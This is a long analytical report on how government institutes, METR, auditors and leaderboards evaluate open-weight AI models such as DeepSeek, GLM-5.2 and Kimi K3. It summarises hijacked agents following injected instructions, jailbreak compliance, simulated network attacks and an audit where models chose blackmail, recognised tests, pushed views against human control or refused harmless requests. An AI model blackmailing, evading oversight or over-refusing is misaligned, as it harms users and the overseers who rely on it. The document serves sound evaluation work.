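The method can also estimate missing scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the CTF-Archive-Diamond hacking test comes from a subset of the challenges. CAISI could infer the full score because it had estimates of how hard the other challenges were.

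But scoring models on a single scale means assuming that one kind of ability explains success on every task. GLM-5.2 fits that assumption badly because it nearly matches the best models in mathematics but trails them by a wide margin in software. Its overall score also depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted five subjects equally in its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, but an evaluator who cared mainly about hacking would weight them differently. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber ability. Only differences between scores on the same scale are meaningful, so an overall score of 800 can't be compared with a cyber score of 800.

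CAISI expresses a gap in months by finding the date when the leading US models reached a similar score. A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but it depends on how fast the leading models were improving. If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points.

### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI's published assessments of open-weight models since September 2025 have mostly covered models from Chinese developers. The table also includes UK AISI's own study and the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3.

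| Published | Institute | Models tested | Tests | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight ability benchmarks and a censorship test | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | Similar to GPT-5, about eight months older |
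| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine ability benchmarks, with tests of security and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, six months older; in cyber, to Opus 4.6, four months older |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks and simulated networks | Four to seven months behind closed models in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and a simulated network | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the leading US models |

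NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. The two groups differed most on security. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

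CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, soon after Moonshot released it. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests the exploitation of known software flaws, well above DeepSeek V3.1's 36.7%. On Cybench, another hacking test, both scored 40.0%, so the modest overall improvement was quite uneven. CAISI also measured how far the model's answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points. They agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The model also had few users, with a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

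In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI compared its results with the developer's. DeepSeek's technical report described the model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have used the results to pick those on which DeepSeek did badly. It could still have chosen a set that favored US models, which is one reason to look at the individual tests.

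CAISI's findings on cost changed between its two DeepSeek evaluations. In September 2025, one US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that met CAISI's conditions for a comparison of similar ability and price.

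### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights, so they could not have downloaded the model from a public site as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. Their mention of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" suggests that they sent requests to a hosted copy. They don't say whether they used Moonshot's ordinary service or a special arrangement, and they don't report the precision of the weights or any check against Moonshot's own scores. They updated the assessment on 12 August, but the new version still describes the weight release as a future event and includes no test of a downloaded copy.

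Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest US models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes also had it attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models.

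In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the successful run therefore doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and an attacker willing to pay for more might succeed more often.

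CAISI's earlier assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The joint assessment gave it 24%, which *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, reports as 24.4%. Neither assessment explains the difference, which is about half a flag per task if all 16 flags are available each time. If the joint score has a similar standard error, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

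A difference in set-up is a more plausible explanation. CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, allowed 300 messages per task and used a setting called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't give these details, so the institutes may have used different agent software, a different message limit or a different host for GLM-5.2. The joint assessment covers both models, so its result that Kimi K3 is better doesn't depend on which GLM-5.2 score is right. But comparing Kimi K3's 32% with CAISI's earlier figure for GLM-5.2 would overstate Kimi K3's lead, at about 11 points instead of eight.

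*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, supports the same ranking with different tests. Irregular had found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved no challenge in one of the firm's test suites. Kimi K3 did meaningfully better on that suite and was more reliable on long tasks. On a harder set, it made progress but had no verified solutions.

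### UK AISI's four-to-seven-month estimate

UK AISI measures how far a new open model lags behind closed models in hacking ability by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well. The 70 short tasks in its July 2026 study cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking encryption and working out how a program operates without its source code. UK AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

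On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a long attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lower end of UK AISI's estimate therefore comes from the short tasks and the upper end from The Last Ones.

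DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't fit neatly within that range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. The estimate is best read as describing the strongest open-weight model at the time, which is also the model that most concerns network defenders.

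UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. If the problem is planning, a person could do the planning and use the model for individual steps, and the shorter lag would then be the relevant one for predicting what attackers could do.

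Cost also affects how useful a model with slightly older abilities is. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so its costs may have differed.

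The estimate describes only past progress. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. UK AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will match those jumps at the same pace as before. Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution in July, which is consistent with open models taking longer to catch up, but it is only one model.

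### National policy and the case for private benchmarks

CAISI has an explicit national purpose. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that the gap between US and Chinese models is widening in CAISI's results but has stayed fairly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

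The mandate clearly influences what CAISI studies. For instance, CAISI chose to measure agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and its published work on open weights has focused on Chinese models. That work is less useful to someone considering a US open-weight model. Lutnick's conclusion also goes well beyond what the tests show, since a model can be weaker than its rivals and still be a sensible choice for a particular job.

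There is less reason to think that policy has distorted the scores. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, used the developer's recommended settings and published results that favoured the Chinese model on cost. It also found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models. UK AISI answers to a different government and used its own short tasks, but like CAISI it found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but the agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI's cyber result is mainly political.

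The disagreement over the trend is harder to settle. CAISI and Artificial Analysis use different benchmarks, and the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. CAISI's estimates also don't show a steadily growing lag. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, and its comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies a lag of about six months in June. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend.

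Part of the disagreement may come from CAISI's private tests. On the public GPQA-Diamond questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have trained on, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On a version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 63%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of CAISI, keeps those puzzles largely secret, so accepting that result doesn't require trusting a test the government wrote.

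These gaps would appear if developers had trained on public questions, but they could have other causes. Scores on some public tests are already near 100%, so a stronger model can't score much higher. Chinese models may also be weaker at long tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of difficult hacking challenges, so test secrecy can't explain the whole difference. The private results are good evidence that the public question-and-answer tests understate the gap, but they don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

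NIST is building more tests of this kind. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the AI Technology Evaluation, a new service that will grade models in selected areas on data that developers don't have. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or dangerous ends. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Scale AI developed DualChem with the centre and ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a dangerous use.

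Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in that argument, though the DeepSeek results give it some support. When the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or for a bias towards particular models. CAISI could make this less of a problem by letting a trusted outsider inspect the questions, or by publishing old ones once it has replaced them. With open-weight models, other institutes can also run their own private tests on the same weights, as UK AISI did with GLM-5.2.

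## METR's tests of open-weight models after release

METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss from documents, but it also runs its own tests. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. This compares a model with people, whereas CAISI's scale measures how far one model is behind another. METR measured several open-weight models in 2025 but has since focused almost entirely on closed ones.

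### Timing the tasks and running the model

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the model has reached it.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because these professionals lack background knowledge of the project.

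If METR has no successful human attempt at a task to time, it estimates how long the task would take a person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

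METR connects the model to an agent program, or scaffold, which gives it tools such as a command line, runs the model's commands and returns the results. Staff adjust this program on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model about six independent times on each task in a separate test set. They search the attempts for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

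### The formula, with an example

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, the curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and e is about 2.718. The slope β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one CAISI uses, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, while CAISI infers it from which models succeed.

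Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an illustrative slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. Its chance of success is about 35% on a task twice as long (116 minutes) and about 65% on a task half as long (29 minutes).

The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8, which means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of four is about 1.386, so:

0.6 × (log₂ 58 − log₂ *t*) = 1.386

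Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length must be 58 minutes halved 2.31 times, which is 58 / 2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. METR's version uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope would be about 0.87.

METR chooses *h* and β for each model to match that model's observed success rates as closely as possible. Many tasks come in families of similar exercises, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no similar tasks. METR shows the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

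### How to read a time horizon

METR (2026) describes a model's time horizon as the amount of human labour that the model can replace half the time. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

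That pattern limits how much users of a cheap open-weight model can gain by running it repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a model with a 35% chance of completing a task would succeed within two attempts 58% of the time, but extra attempts don't help on tasks it always fails.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which often changes a result by a factor of two in either direction. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting also included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR's 2025 results for open-weight models predate this correction.

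### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

METR published a report on DeepSeek-V3 on 12 February 2025 and one on DeepSeek-R1 on 5 March. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it acts. V3, released less than a month before R1, doesn't. METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and tested a copy of R1 that a third party hosted.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* used 76 tasks, 69 from the suite also used for V3 and seven from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The 76 tasks took people between five minutes and eight hours. Many tested skills that could make an autonomous model dangerous, such as carrying out cyberattacks, doing AI research, or copying itself to new machines and adapting to them. METR made the tasks easier than the real activities, so failure was a good sign that R1 wasn't dangerous, though success would not have proved that it was.

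R1 had a 50% horizon of just over 35 minutes, compared with just under 33 minutes for V3. R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No model in the comparison had an 80% horizon above 20 minutes.

The small gap between R1 and V3 surprised METR, because DeepSeek had reported that R1 improved on V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two programming benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly test whether a model can solve a self-contained problem. METR's tasks also require a model to use tools, notice its errors and change course, and R1 was bad at recovering from mistakes.

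METR also tested R1 on six of the RE-Bench problems, each of which asks for the largest possible improvement to a machine-learning system. For comparison, it had 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Given 16 hours per problem, R1 performed about as well as an expert at the 28th percentile. It needed 16 hours to match what o1 did in one hour. METR concluded that R1 was unlikely to speed up AI research significantly.

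METR described the best open-weight models as performing as well as the leading models from seven months earlier, at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the cost. The lag between releases is shorter. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. METR's seven months includes the time between R1's release and the report.

### Qwen, gpt-oss and Kimi

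METR evaluated Chinese models again in June 2025, in a joint evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists it alongside tests of closed models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. As of November 2026, this evaluation was METR's most recent full capability report on an open-weight model, although METR has since added two others to its public time-horizon graph.

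| Model | Full capability report | Added to the time-horizon graph |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 February 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 March 2025 | 6 March 2025 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | 27 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 6 August 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | None | 19 November 2025 |

METR added gpt-oss-120b one day after OpenAI published the weights. A measurement normally takes at least a week, so METR had probably started before the release.

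The circulating figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, come from a comment on an online forum. METR confirms in its update log that it measured the model, and gives the date but not the result. The figures are plausible but unconfirmed. If both are right, the slope of the curve would be about 0.7 per doubling, a little steeper than the 0.6 in the example above.

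A horizon of 58 minutes would put Kimi K2 Thinking level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 56 minutes on the same version of METR's suite and came out about eight and a half months earlier. But the confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 28 to 94 minutes, so the lag could easily be several months longer or shorter. On the day it added Kimi, METR also added OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a reported horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, nearly three times the unconfirmed figure for Kimi.

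In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had covered, and every remeasured model that its announcement names is closed. A forum user who worked with the released data reported that it contained no Chinese model. METR's long-run trend still includes GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019, but that result comes from the old suite.

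The older open-weight results are hard to place on the current graph because METR changed its test suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% under the new version, and one GPT-4 model's fell by 57%. METR would have to retest Kimi K2 Thinking to learn whether its result would rise or fall. All eight models that METR added to the graph between 3 February and 8 May 2026 were closed.

### Why METR measures few open-weight models

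METR says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable release. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon, so the gaps in its coverage include closed models too.

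METR left 19 models out of the January update because some were no longer available, some needed substantial changes to the agent program, and some had been so far behind the best models at release that they were unlikely to change the trend. The last reason makes METR much less likely to include open-weight models. METR wants to know how quickly the most capable systems are improving, and a model that trails them by several months adds little information about that trend, even if it is the most capable model available for download.

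*How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted online, claims that METR adds models only when it expects them to advance the frontier. This fairly describes most of METR's additions in 2026, but it is too strong overall, since neither DeepSeek-V3 nor R1 advanced the frontier.

Testing open-weight models also takes extra work. METR looks for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because most of METR's tasks are private, keeps no record of the requests. Smyth and colleagues found that the choice of host can change the results, and an unreliable host slows the work. METR had to exclude about 3% of its R1 runs because the host's service was unstable. It could avoid depending on a host by running the weights on its own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it would then need the hardware and the staff to maintain it.

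METR can test closed models more easily than open-weight ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports that it had published by November 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with developers, and the other three were its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to their models.

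The limits of METR's task suite are a weaker reason for the gap. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the current suite as nearly saturated, because the strongest models can already do most of it, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Open-weight models are more likely to fall within the range the suite can measure. GLM-5.2, for example, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR puts at about 12 hours.

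### Generic agent programs and untrained models

METR usually runs models in one of two general-purpose agent programs, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions and rates them before the program carries one out. Developers often build more elaborate programs for their own models, and a model might perform better in one of those.

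The choice of agent program made little difference for two closed models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose agent programs, ReAct and Triframe, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. METR tested no open-weight model this way. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that success rates differed by at most eight percentage points when the same model ran in different agent programs. But the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so a poor choice of program could make a cheap open-weight model look expensive.

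These results are less reassuring for a model that has had little training as an agent. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR told it to write commands in marked blocks of text. R1 sometimes issued several commands at once or made up results for commands that had never run. With less than a week's work on the agent program, METR noticeably improved R1's performance on practice tasks. METR calls this effort moderate and says more work might reveal significantly greater ability. It also did not check whether R1 could deliberately underperform.

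Fine-tuning could matter more than the agent program. METR suspected that R1 made mistakes because it lacked further training, and speculated that basic training in agent work might improve it significantly. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could try this, but METR tested only the model that DeepSeek had released. R1's 35-minute horizon is therefore a reasonable estimate for the model as released, but a minimum for what someone willing to train it could get.

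We don't know how far above that minimum a trained version would score. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss barely improved its hacking, which is some evidence against a large gain. But OpenAI trained that version on hacking challenges, whereas R1 needed help with more basic skills, such as issuing one command and waiting for the result. Giving an open-weight model a few weeks of agent training and measuring its time horizon before and after would test this directly.

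METR also had less information about R1 than it gets about some closed models. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions that made METR more confident in its measurements. DeepSeek was not involved in the tests of its models. However, METR could publish the results without any company's approval, whereas OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

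### Beth Barnes on open weights and safety research

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, said in an interview recorded on 17 February 2025, between the reports on V3 and R1, that she had changed her mind about open weights. She had originally thought releasing them was very dangerous because nobody can reverse it, and because better agent programs or fine-tuning might later make a released model much more harmful. She still considered that risk hard to rule out, even for the models of the time.

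But researchers had used open-weight models for a lot of valuable safety work. People outside AI companies could modify the models and read their reasoning, which restricted services often prevent. Barnes thought this also helped policymakers, who could consult independent people with experience of running experiments. She had become more sceptical of the argument that only a few companies would handle the technology responsibly and so should keep it to themselves.

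She concluded that open releases had clearly done more good than harm up to that point, mainly because of their effect on safety research. She thought the case for some other kinds of openness was much stronger than the case for publishing weights.

Barnes was judging models that could complete half-hour tasks about half the time. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed UK AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The research benefits she described still apply to such models, and independent researchers arguably need access to them more than they needed access to earlier ones. But the possible harm from an irreversible release is also greater, so her conclusion about the models of early 2025 doesn't automatically apply to those of late 2026.

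## Academic groups, leaderboards and independent practitioners

University researchers, benchmark builders and individuals can test a published model without a government mandate or a contract with its developer. They have studied subjects that government institutes and METR have mostly not covered, such as whether a model is honest under pressure and how it handles harmful requests in African languages. Some publish enough of their records for others to find their mistakes, but many omit basic details of how they ran their tests.

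### One auditor's tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI measured how well Kimi K3 could hack, but not whether it was honest or would harm people on its own initiative. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested both and came out on 10 August, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. Its only named author is Ajay Agarwal, who publishes as Anzen Research.

Agarwal tested the model in two set-ups. In the first, Moonshot hosted it with reasoning on and its own filter active. In the second, the hosting company Together AI ran the published weights with reasoning off and no filter. Both used single messages, no tools and the host's default settings.

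| Test | Moonshot's service | Published weights on Together |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in an invented workplace scenario (100 runs each) | 4% | 22–26%, depending on the grading method |
| Honesty score under pressure, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users on topics that involve undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

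Kimi K3 appears to refuse most harmless requests when tested through Moonshot's service, but the published weights refuse very few. Agarwal traces those refusals to Moonshot's filter, which often returned a blank reply. The difference in blackmail is also too large to be chance. Agarwal attributes it and the change in honesty to the reasoning setting, but the host and filter changed at the same time, so any of the three could be responsible. Anyone with access to a suitable host could help separate the causes by running the published weights with reasoning on and no filter.

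Among Agarwal's three comparison models, DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In two other scenarios, Kimi K3 never leaked information or caused a death.

Kimi K3 often recognised that it was in a test. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records by hand, and all of them identified the situation as a test. Of these, 42 quoted the name of the published test, "agentic misalignment", and 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers created it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the low blackmail rate on Moonshot's service is weak evidence of safety. But recognition did not reliably prevent blackmail. On Together, Kimi K3 recognised the blackmail scenario in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter.

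Outsiders can check much of this work because Agarwal published the test logs and the code that draws the charts. The audit describes all its logs as public, but Kimi K3's answers to individual questions on the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tests are missing. The refusal rates in an appendix also don't match those in the main text. Moonshot had only four days to respond before publication.

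OpenAI also revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use after Agarwal sent biology test questions to its models, which served as both comparison models and graders. An audit of an open-weight model can therefore still depend on a closed developer's permission, though a government institute would be less likely to face this problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, and that some impose legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder testing.

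### Conflicting findings on safety and hacking

Academic groups disagree about whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. *aiXamine* (2026) found that the strongest open-weight models match or exceed closed models on safety alignment, which it judges largely by refusals. *DeepSight* (2026) found little difference on text, but a wider gap in favour of closed models when tasks also involved images. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested models as agents and found open-weight models far behind closed ones.

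OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among the safest open-weight models in *aiXamine*, but in DTap's tests it carried out 70.0% of harmful tasks when the user asked for them directly. When the harmful instruction came from another source, such as a document the agent was reading, the attack succeeded 32.8% of the time. The model refused to write openly malicious code more reliably than it refused to steal credentials or weaken access permissions when the request presented this as legitimate work. A company could reasonably rely on the *aiXamine* result for a chatbot, but DTap's results are more relevant if it plans to give the model access to its email and files.

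Testers also got different results for GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. CAISI had found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. Both results can be right if SaferAI's tasks looked more like ordinary professional work. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals looked strong, but they were so frequent that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test and measure the model's ability.

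Tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability were similarly split. The security company Semgrep tested whether models could find one kind of flaw, in which an application lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, at about $0.17 per flaw found, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32%, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the company's long, multi-step challenges, on which Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. The Semgrep scores support the narrow claim that GLM-5.2 finds one kind of flaw cheaply and effectively. They don't support Hindustan Times' much broader claim that it matches Anthropic's Mythos-class model, because the scores the article cites are for weaker Claude models.

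### How composite indices and preference rankings work

Leaderboards are the fastest outside evaluators. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) cited the model's Artificial Analysis ranking the next day. Safety results seldom appear as quickly. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, capability and price are measured continuously and publicly, while developers run safety tests privately, against their own standards and with no obligation to publish.

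Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index by combining scores from about ten tests into one number. That number depends on which tests the firm includes and how much weight it gives each. If an index weighted mathematics and coding equally, a model that scored 90 in mathematics and 50 in coding would tie with one that scored 70 in both, although the second would be more useful to a programmer.

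Epoch AI's index works much like CAISI's scale, so it can compare models that haven't all been run on the same tests. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The number is easy to compare over time, but it doesn't show which skills account for the gap.

Arena ranks models by user preference. A user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The usual method for turning these votes into ratings uses the same kind of curve as CAISI's scale, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between the two. The votes cover a wide range of real requests and reflect qualities that are hard to score automatically, such as tone or the look of a web page. But voters can prefer a fluent wrong answer, and few will check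 a long calculation or notice a security flaw in working code.

These methods rank models differently. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 third among all available models on the Intelligence Index and second on Arena's web development ranking, while CAISI (2026) judged it similar overall to a closed model six months older. None of these results shows whether the model is safe.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objects to measuring the gap between open and closed models by a single composite score, because the subjects that matter change every 12 to 18 months and an index can lag behind. They have moved from chat and simple mathematics to complex coding and, increasingly, specialised work in fields such as law and accounting. He gives the example of Gemini 3, which had excellent scores although few people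 were using it for agent work.

Lambert also explains how developers with less money keep up on established tests. Leading US companies pay very high prices for training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for succeeding. Other developers, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. They can therefore catch up quickly on anything an index already measures, but more slowly on new kinds of work with private data. Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US companies do, but he rejects this as the sole explanation for their results. He describes their models as strong but less robust, for instance with long contexts.

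### The gap on public and private benchmarks

Lambert names WeirdML as one of the tests on which open-weight models are very far behind. The test consists of unusual machine-learning problems for models to solve. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post about the benchmark, describes 19 tasks. A model gets five tries in each run, and the best one counts. The testers then average the results for each task across its runs, usually five. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched that model's advance on these tasks.

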